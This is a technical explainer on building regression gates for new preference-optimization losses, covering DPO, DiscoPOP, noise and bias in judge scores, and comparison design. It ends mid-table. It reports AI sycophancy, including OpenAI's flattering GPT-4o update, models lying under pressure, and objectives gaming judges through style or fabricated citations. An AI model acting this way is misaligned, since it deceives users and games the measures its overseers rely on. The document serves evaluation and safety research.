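# Screening new preference-optimization objectives for losses in safety, honesty and resistance to sycophancy

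## What a preference objective is and what a regression gate checks

A preference objective is a loss function for training a language model on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Training lowers the loss, so its formula determines which changes to the model count as progress. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally train it on the pairs using the preference objective. This last stage strongly affects how the finished assistant talks, what it declines to do and how readily it defers to a user.

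New objectives appear often, and AI systems now write some of them. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose loss functions and tested about a hundred. A new objective can make answers more useful while damaging behaviour that nobody measured. A regression gate is a set of tests meant to catch this damage, with thresholds fixed in advance. A new objective must pass them before anyone adopts it or uses it as a starting point for further search. The gate has to test behaviour because the loss contains very little information about how the model will behave.

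### Pairs, the reference model and ρ

Each training example has a prompt *x*, a better answer *y_w* and a worse answer *y_l* (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Human raters or another language model choose which answer is better. This label only compares the two answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that it does not show whether the better answer was any good.

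Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such pairs, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model that scores answers roughly as the raters would. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving far from its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) eliminated the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, needs only a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

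The derivation is short. Under the RLHF penalty, the best possible model has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that equation round gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

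Here π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor, which nobody can afford to compute. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is the log-ratio difference, ρ:

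$$\rho = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l), \qquad \text{where } \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The quantity ℓ(*y*) is the answer's log-ratio, positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. So ρ measures how much more the model has raised the better answer than the worse one. The DPO loss is an average over all pairs in the data:

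$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\rho)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model equals its reference, ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training widens the gap, with most force on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

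### The f(βρ) family

Other curves can replace the logistic one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that learning from pairs is a binary classification problem, and that any sensible classification loss *f* gives a preference objective when applied to βρ. DPO uses the logistic loss, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), as Tang and colleagues write it, uses a hinge loss. The values below use β = 0.1.

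| Objective | f(βρ) | Loss at ρ = 0 | Loss at ρ = 10 | As ρ grows past 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | keeps falling towards 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (βρ − 1)² | 1 | 0 | rises again |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1 | 0 | stays at 0 |

The three losses differ mainly in the last column. If the raters always agree, the logistic loss keeps rewarding a wider gap without limit, the squared loss penalises a gap wider than its target, and the hinge loss stops rewarding a wider gap once it reaches the margin. Tang and colleagues list other classification losses, such as the exponential, that had no corresponding preference objective when they wrote. Many candidates are therefore possible, and most need only a one-line code change.

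Some well-known objectives fall outside the family. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original SLiC as applying the hinge to raw log-probabilities, with no reference model, and adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of a good answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs no pairs because it scores single answers, labelled desirable or undesirable, against a baseline. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) drops the reference model and adds a penalty, based on the odds of the two answers, to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token, and requires the better answer to lead by a set margin.

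### Only the difference counts

Suppose training has lowered the better answer's log-ratio by 5 and the worse answer's by 15. Then ρ = −5 − (−15) = 10. According to the table, the squared and hinge losses have reached zero and the DPO loss has more than halved. Yet both answers are now less likely than they were under the reference model, the better one by a factor of about 150 and the worse one by a factor of about 3.3 million (the logarithms are natural).

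Raising the better answer by 5 and lowering the worse by 5 would give the same ρ, as would raising the better by 15 and the worse by 5. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that these three outcomes may produce vastly different models, though DPO's loss is the same for all of them. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, a defect that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Once the gap is wide, the training signal fades, and nothing pushes the better answer's log-probability back up if it has fallen.

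IPO was meant to hold the model closer to its reference, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not how far each has moved. SimPO has a similar property, since its loss also depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. KTO, ORPO and the original SLiC do not, because each has a term that depends on a single answer's probability.

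Probabilities over all possible answers add up to one, so when the two listed answers lose probability, other answers gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two listed answers during DPO training and found that it fell steadily. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the better answer's probability, and shows that the lost probability can shift to answers with the opposite meaning.

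The probability that preferred answers lose can also go to harmless paraphrases or to better answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the better answer is worth 8 and the worse one 6. Making the 8s more likely would make that model's answers worse. The case is plausible, because about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. A falling log-probability is therefore only a reason to investigate further, by reading or scoring what the model now writes.

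### Prompts outside the data

The loss does not measure how the model responds to prompts that appear in no pair. For example, a dataset might contain questions about cooking, code and travel but no requests for help building a weapon. Training on the recipes changes weights that the model also uses to refuse weapon requests. If the model stops refusing them, that does not change any term in the loss. Two objectives can therefore perform equally well on the pairs but produce models that respond quite differently to a weapon request.

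Theory supports the worry, at least for answers the data do not cover. RLHF samples new answers from the model during training and penalises drift in them, whereas DPO and its relatives evaluate only the answers in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that neither DPO nor IPO can guarantee any level of performance unless the data have very broad coverage. For DPO, this holds even when the trained model's implied reward is accurate on the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that the DPO loss, however low it goes, does not explicitly push the model towards good answers missing from the preference pairs.

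One reply comes from Meng and colleagues, who found that models trained with SimPO stayed close to their starting model even though SimPO has no penalty for drift. They credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. This is reassuring about average drift, but the average can be small even when a model changes a lot on a few kinds of prompt, and harmful requests are a small share of any ordinary dataset. A second reply, from Guo and colleagues, is to change the loss by using a fuller regularizer that fixes how every unlisted answer moves relative to the reference. Their analysis takes one prompt at a time, so it constrains unlisted answers to a known prompt but doesn't cover prompts that nobody supplied. For now, a new objective's effect on refusals has to be measured.

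### The five side effects

*Refusal erosion* is how much the share of plainly harmful requests a model refuses falls after preference training. The opposite fault, *over-refusal*, is declining harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A gate has to check for both, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test with only harmful requests.

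One possible regression is that the model becomes easier to jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would refuse if asked plainly, for instance by putting the request in a story or a cipher. A model can refuse plain requests as reliably as before and still comply more often with disguised ones.

*Sycophancy* means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. One narrow measure is the sycophantic agreement rate, the rate at which a model drops a correct answer after the user objects without giving a reason. Sycophancy covers much more than this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

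*Lost truthfulness.* The model makes more false statements, whether by repeating popular misconceptions or by inventing facts.

*Lost calibration.* A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. Calibration can get worse even if the model keeps every correct answer it had, because it can become just as confident in its wrong answers.

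A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when what it says matches its beliefs. To test honesty separately, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't push it to say otherwise, then check whether that answer changes under pressure. A model that repeats a myth it believes is untruthful but honest. A model is lying if it gives the right poverty rate in response to a neutral question but a more convenient figure when asked to draft a press statement.

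Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). They conclude that most truthfulness benchmarks measure what a model knows, so a good score on one is weak evidence that the model will say what it knows when pressured.

### The parts of a gate

In software, a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A regression gate for preference objectives has five parts. The candidate is the new objective, or the model trained with it. The comparator is a model trained with an established objective, usually DPO, on the same data from the same starting checkpoint. The tests cover the five side effects. Each test has a threshold, which is the largest loss relative to the comparator that the developers will tolerate. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority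 margin. The last part is the decision, made in advance, about what happens to a candidate that fails.

The comparator is the part people are most tempted to leave out. Any preference training can shift refusals and confidence, so a drop measured only from the starting checkpoint may come from the data or from preference training in general. Measuring how much of the drop the new objective caused requires a comparator trained alongside.

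OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, without a regression gate for sycophancy, and started to withdraw it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy. Expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched because of positive signals from users who had tried it. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems of model behaviour as launch-blocking. This was a product update, not a trial of a new loss function, but the release decision lacked the same safeguard. OpenAI measured users' approval without measuring sycophancy, and it had no threshold at which the testers' concerns would stop the launch.

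Building a gate goes in this order:

1. Compare: set up training so that candidate and comparator differ in the objective and in nothing else.
2. Test: choose measurements for each of the five side effects.
3. Validate the tests: run a positive control, a model known to have the fault, and check that they detect it.
4. Set the thresholds, using what the validation showed about how noisy each test is.
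5. Run the gate on real candidates, by hand or inside an automated search.

Evaluators set the thresholds before they see the candidates' scores because a large gain in helpfulness would make it easy to decide that a small loss in refusals was acceptable all along.

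## How new objectives are selected, and what the selecting scores miss

Researchers usually choose between preference objectives using a helpfulness judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers by general quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists six preference-optimization methods from 2024. The papers for four of them, including KTO and SimPO, report only judge scores in the main body.

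Three judge benchmarks are used repeatedly. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks each of the model's answers out of ten. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the model's answer.

### The DiscoPOP search

Lu and colleagues automated this kind of selection in 2024 and published their prompts, code and a run log. Their search repeated five steps:

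1. GPT-4 receives the code of four established losses (DPO, the hinge loss, IPO and a paired version of KTO), the MT-Bench score of each, and an instruction to maximise performance.
2. It replies with a rationale, a name and a Python function for a new loss.
3. Unit tests check that the function runs and returns output of the right shape. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
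4. The new loss replaces DPO in a fixed recipe. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on example answers, trains on a preference dataset for two epochs, which takes about half an hour on eight GPUs.
5. GPT-4, now acting as judge, scores the trained model on MT-Bench, and the score goes back to the GPT-4 that proposes losses.

GPT-4 received only one score per candidate as feedback on how the trained model behaved, and it sometimes misread that score. For example, after a sum of the logistic and hinge losses scored 7.74, GPT-4 wrote that the combined loss had slightly outperformed the logistic baseline, which had scored 7.89.

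Lu and colleagues catalogued the seven best candidates and singled out one, which they named DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization). It blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

$$f(\beta\rho) = \left(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\right)\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The logistic function σ sets the weights of the two terms. The DPO term gets nearly all the weight when the model ranks a pair firmly the wrong way (ρ well below zero), and the exponential term does when the model ranks it firmly the right way. The search kept β at 0.05, so βρ/τ equals ρ, and the weight shifts almost entirely from the DPO term to the exponential term as ρ goes from −5 to 5.

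The changeover makes the loss rise over part of its range. At ρ = 0, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is only 0.69. As ρ rises from there, weight shifts to the exponential term faster than the two terms shrink, so the total rises. With β at 0.05, the loss has a local minimum of 0.786 at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum of 0.878 at ρ = 1.44. Between those points, training can lower the loss by favouring the worse answer, and every pair starts in that range, at ρ = 0.

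In a task where a small model learned to write positive film reviews, Lu and colleagues found 92% of the training pairs past the hump in the loss and only 1.35% in the stretch that slopes the wrong way. The two answers in those few pairs were unusually close in quality, and the researchers suggest that the dip in the loss may catch mislabelled examples. But at β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and at β = 2.5 and above training collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05, so its scores did not reflect either failure.

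### Noise in the scores

DiscoPOP scored 7.916 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.888, a lead of 0.028, or about 4.5 points in total over 160 scored answers. A second DPO model, the official release that the recipe reproduces, scored 7.810. The two DPO models differed by 0.078, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead, even though they were trained with the same loss.

Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favors those whose scores are inflated by noise. One pair of DPO models suggests, though weakly, that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.055. If that estimate is right, the best of 100 candidates that were all exactly as good as DPO would score about 0.14 above DPO's true score by luck. That is more than the 0.09 by which the best real candidate, DBAQL, beat DPO.

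| Objective | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, trained for the study | 7.888 | 11.23% | 12.81% |
| DPO, official release | 7.810 | 11.99% | 14.73% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 11.41% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 14.89% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 14.78% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15% | 10.67% |

On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's win rate was 13.21% and DPO's was 11.23%, each with a standard error of about one point. After correction for answer length, DiscoPOP led the official DPO model by 0.05 points. DBAQL, which had scored highest on MT-Bench, scored below both DPO models. PFL, which had also beaten DPO on MT-Bench, scored lowest.

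Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP, which came only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, partly because it did well on later tasks, including AlpacaEval. Its AlpacaEval score is therefore not an independent check, although they call AlpacaEval a held-out test and did not use it in the search itself. GPT-4 models also judged both benchmarks, so any bias peculiar to that family would raise both scores together.

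Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the noise more generally, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, with a single judge and a generic scoring rubric, the smallest difference distinguishable from noise was 0.54 on a five-point scale, or nearly one point out of ten. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered were smaller than that. Two models from the same checkpoint give more similar answers than Anand's 42 systems do, so the threshold for comparing them may be lower, but it would have to be more than thirty times lower to make DiscoPOP's lead detectable.

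The paper and its appendices describe two further evaluations. In one, GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts, and DiscoPOP came slightly behind DPO. In the other, a sentiment classifier scored the film-review task. None of the four evaluations measures refusals, jailbreaks, sycophancy, truthfulness or calibration, so they can't show whether DiscoPOP is as safe as DPO. The omission is understandable in a demonstration that such a search can work, and Lu and colleagues advise putting a content filter on every output.

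Lu and colleagues' results already contained one warning sign, because DiscoPOP ranked preference pairs kept back from training less accurately than DPO, SLiC or PADLL. Selecting by the judge's score had produced an objective that learned the labelled preferences less well than its rivals. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) avoided a judge in its own automated search by using simulated control tasks where the true reward is known, but open-ended conversation has no such reward.

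### What judges reward

More questions and repeated runs can reduce noise, but they do not change what a judge counts as a good answer. To study this on the 500-question Arena-Hard benchmark, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that it gave a verdict on five criteria as well as an overall preference, without telling it how to weigh the criteria. They then correlated each criterion's score with the overall score, averaging over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

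| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style alone predicted the overall ranking. These figures are correlations, though, and the criteria overlap, since a model that writes well also tends to get more right. The figure for safety is also low because most models' safety scores were nearly identical, as one would expect if few of the questions invite anything dangerous. Safety could therefore do little to separate the models, however heavily the judge weighed it.

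In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered all of their top-scoring model's answers, one type of alteration at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compared with 96% for making every answer sarcastic and 63% for compressing every answer. The alterations were not equal in size, because the sarcastic answers were rewritten throughout in a deliberately obnoxious tone, while the wrong ones differed in a single fact. Even so, the 13% drop is small enough that a candidate objective could introduce one serious falsehood into each answer and still easily raise the model's score by slightly improving its style.

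Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests that have known right answers, to see whether judge scores correlate with any other measure. They tested three fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models before and after adding DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
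| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard rose by 4.6 to 22.8 points while world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8. Safety rose in all three cases, so this table is no evidence that DPO makes models less safe. It does show that a large gain with the judge can accompany a measurable loss elsewhere. (Feuer and colleagues treat world knowledge as a stand-in for honesty, which is too generous.)

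The more troubling result for anyone comparing objectives is in an appendix, which reports the effects of training the UltraChat model with different objectives. ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 4.4 to 11.5 but lowered safety from 47.9 to 43.1. IPO raised Arena-Hard further, to 15.7, and safety slightly, to 48.5. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would know that both objectives had beaten the starting model but would miss ORPO's drop in safety.

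The small differences call for caution because the appendix and the main table disagree. The UltraChat model with DPO has a safety score of 46.8 in the appendix but 48.5 in the main table, and the starting model's Arena-Hard score also differs. The safety average combines jailbreaks, toxic text, social bias, hazardous knowledge and over-refusal, so ORPO's fall cannot be attributed to any one of them.

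### Newer judges and narrower questions

A judge's score is fair evidence of which answers people will like. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. In a comparison of eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from unnamed models, but only 0.40 with HELM, a suite of tests with answer keys. Teams also need judges because they could not afford to have people rate every candidate in a search of a hundred.

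The judges in these 2024 studies are now old, and some of their faults are smaller in newer judges. The best-known fault was a preference for longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the judge's verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). They used only one set of instructions and warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared everywhere.

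Judges have improved even more at recognizing correct answers. On JudgeBench, where each pair contains one objectively correct answer and one incorrect one, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 96% of the time. A current judge would therefore probably penalize false answers more heavily than the 13% that Feuer and colleagues measured, but finding out how much more would require repeating their experiment. On MT-Bench, agreement with human experts was only slightly higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (85%) than for GPT-4o (83%). The human labels in that benchmark record preferences, and a judge that gets better at spotting errors does not necessarily get better at predicting what people prefer.

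Other biases remain:

- *Position.* Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 departed from an even split by 8 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.
- *Formatting.* *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that a preference for headings, bullet points and other structure can dominate a verdict even when the content is the same.
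- *Self-preference.* The same survey notes that judges may favour answers from their own model family, which is a conflict of interest when a developer uses one of its models to check another.
- *Authority.* *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes evidence that judges may favour answers with citations even when the citations are fabricated. An objective that taught a model to invent references could gain from this.

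A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, with sampling at a temperature of 1, repeating a judgment reversed it 13.6% of the time on average. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but cannot remove a bias, because a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B, for example, had one of the highest repeatability scores that Norman and colleagues recorded.

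Asking more questions has a limit too. Anand defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where σ_s² is the variance due to the systems themselves and σ_sj² is the variance due to particular judges liking particular systems. The second term does not shrink as questions accumulate, since every question goes to the same judge. For MT-Bench questions with a generic rubric, this ceiling was 0.60 across all nine of Anand's judges and 0.80 across the six current ones.

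Anand found that asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, helped far more and raised the ceiling to 0.986. The comparison has to run in both orders, because a system shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system shown second. Even with both orders and AlpacaEval's full set of questions, one judge could not reliably detect a difference of less than 9.8 points in win rate, and DiscoPOP's gain over DPO was only 2.0 points.

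On safety tests, the most encouraging results come from model judges given narrow instructions. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied a specific rubric, and each matched the human consensus on about 91% of nearly a thousand items. *PowerBench* (2026) measures refusals of requests to shift power, using a judge instructed to look at "completion, not tone". An answer counts as compliance if it does the task and as a refusal if it doesn't, however polite or grumbling it is. On a sample of 60 transcripts, this judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

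Scores depend on the judge even when the rubric is explicit. The *PowerBench* team ran a second judge over 2,880 responses, and it disagreed with the first on 151. In 133 of those cases, only the first judge labeled the response a refusal, so switching to the second would have lowered the measured refusal rate by about four percentage points with no change in any model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found larger effects when ten reasoning models judged whether answers were accurate. More detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge shifted it by up to 56.1, although the judges' overall accuracy seldom changed much. A gate should therefore use the same judge, with the same instructions, for the candidate and its comparator. Adding judges to a panel protects less than it appears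 to, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

These repairs leave MT-Bench's questions unchanged, and those questions test whether a model follows instructions and keeps up a conversation. Even a perfect judge with a perfect rubric couldn't tell from the 160 answers how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon, or to a user who objects to a correct answer. Detecting changes in those responses requires prompts that include such requests and objections.

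### When users are the judges

Human approval has the same weakness when used as a selecting score, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The error was in how OpenAI decided that the new model was better. The episode isn't evidence against DPO or any other pairwise loss, because OpenAI trained the update by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

OpenAI describes a review with four parts. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A small share of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The offline results generally looked good and the users liked the new version. With no sycophancy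 test to set against these results, OpenAI gave them more weight than the testers' unease.

In OpenAI's early assessment, the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test used to evaluate the model also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing.

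By the Sunday after launch it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then announced several changes to its process:

- Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems can now block a launch, on the strength of proxy measurements or testers' impressions if need be, even when A/B tests look good.
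- Sycophancy tests become part of the deployment process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some launches will have an opt-in trial phase, in which users give feedback before general release.
- Release notes will describe known limitations, including for small updates.

The first change is the closest to a regression gate, because it lets a behavioural fault block a model that scores better on approval. People must still decide for each launch how bad a fault has to be. That is feasible for OpenAI, which had updated its product five times in about a year, but harder in a search like DiscoPOP's, which can evaluate a hundred candidates before anyone reads any of their answers.

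## Setting up a comparison that isolates the objective

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training with a new objective, the cause may instead be the preference pairs, a starting checkpoint with fragile refusals, or more intensive training than the developers usually do with DPO. To isolate the objective, a comparison has to hold all three constant.

It is easy to blame the wrong cause for a rise in sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the sycophantic agreement rate of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, rose from 12% to 32% during DPO training. Anyone who had used SimPO instead would also have seen a rise and might have blamed SimPO. But all six other objectives they tried raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, and on part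 of the data, swapping the models that wrote the better and worse answers cut the rate from 35% to 0.6%.

Wrong labels also affect many objectives at once. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy. In a simplified setting, they found that if half the labels are flipped at random, a model trained with any loss in the f(βρ) family ranks new pairs no better than chance.

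Even with correct labels, the effect of a loss depends on which answers are compared. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a step of DPO makes an answer more likely only if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the model currently predicts. The proof ignores the effect that training on one answer has on similar answers. The same answer can therefore gain probability in one dataset and lose it in another, so every model in the comparison has to train on the same pairs of answers, not just the same prompts.

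### The arms

The comparison needs four arms, as clinical trials call groups that receive different treatments:

- *The untouched starting model* takes every test without further training. DPO may itself have eroded refusals, and a candidate that merely matched DPO would then be worse than the model the developers began with.
- *A DPO comparator*, which the evaluators train themselves. A downloaded DPO model is a poor substitute, as the gap between the two DPO models in the DiscoPOP study showed.
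- *Supervised training on the better answers alone* shows how much of a change comes from imitating those answers. In OLMo-3-7B, this arm produced less than half of DPO's rise in sycophancy, so most of the rise depended on the contrast with the worse answers.
- *The candidate.*

The three trained arms use the same data, number of training tokens and seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The supervised arm trains on one answer per pair and DPO trains on both, so if the answers are about equally long, the supervised arm needs two passes through the data to match DPO's token count. Comparing a checkpoint saved after the first pass with the final model shows whether the second pass mattered.

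All trained arms also start from the same checkpoint, which complicates testing objectives that include their own supervised term. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO in its original form, directly from the base model, and got a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 14.8%. When they did the supervised training first and then used only ORPO's preference term, the rate was 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. A comparison of the original ORPO with DPO would therefore have mostly measured the difference between their training pipelines.

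Changes also need to be measured against a fixed model. When developers apply DPO in stages, each stage usually takes the previous stage's model as its reference, so changes measured against the current reference can't be compared across stages. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by scoring every stage against the original model. Their results also differed by dataset, which is a reason to use more than one. When training for helpfulness followed training for harmlessness, the share of harmlessness pairs on which the model had improved over the original fell from 67.0% to 61.4% on HH-RLHF, but went from 95.6% to 95.9% on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

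A fifth arm, a "sham" DPO run, is worth adding if there is compute to spare. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes one that used the same prompts and number of updates as the real run but randomly swapped the better and worse answers. If refusals fall in the sham arm too, the likely cause is that training disturbed the model's weights, since the labels carried no information.

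### Why one value of β is not enough

In the RLHF derivation, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so one would expect a larger β to keep the model closer. In practice β also changes the size of the training steps. The slope of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \rho} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

and the β in front shrinks every update when β is small. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models training as stopping once this slope falls below some tolerance *t*. Solving for ρ gives the gap at which training stops:

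$$\rho^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2t$$

Below β = 2*t* the model hardly moves at all. The gap is widest at about β = 4.6*t* and then shrinks again.

Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by measuring its KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two models are, is the average of the log-ratio ℓ(*y*) over answers that the trained model writes. The model stayed close to its reference at β = 0.0005. The divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was 0.54 at β = 0.01. These runs used plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, hide much of the effect except when β is very small.

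Other abilities can rise and fall with β too. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β, starting afresh each time, and tested them on small sets of probes. Each probe's score is the log-probability per token of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability per token. The table gives some of the results for Mistral-7B. The last column is the preference margin, which measures how widely the model separates better answers from worse ones.

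| β | Logic | Resisting false claims | Preference margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +1.09 | 1.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −0.70 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +1.29 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | +1.55 | 5.0 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | +0.87 | 4.5 |
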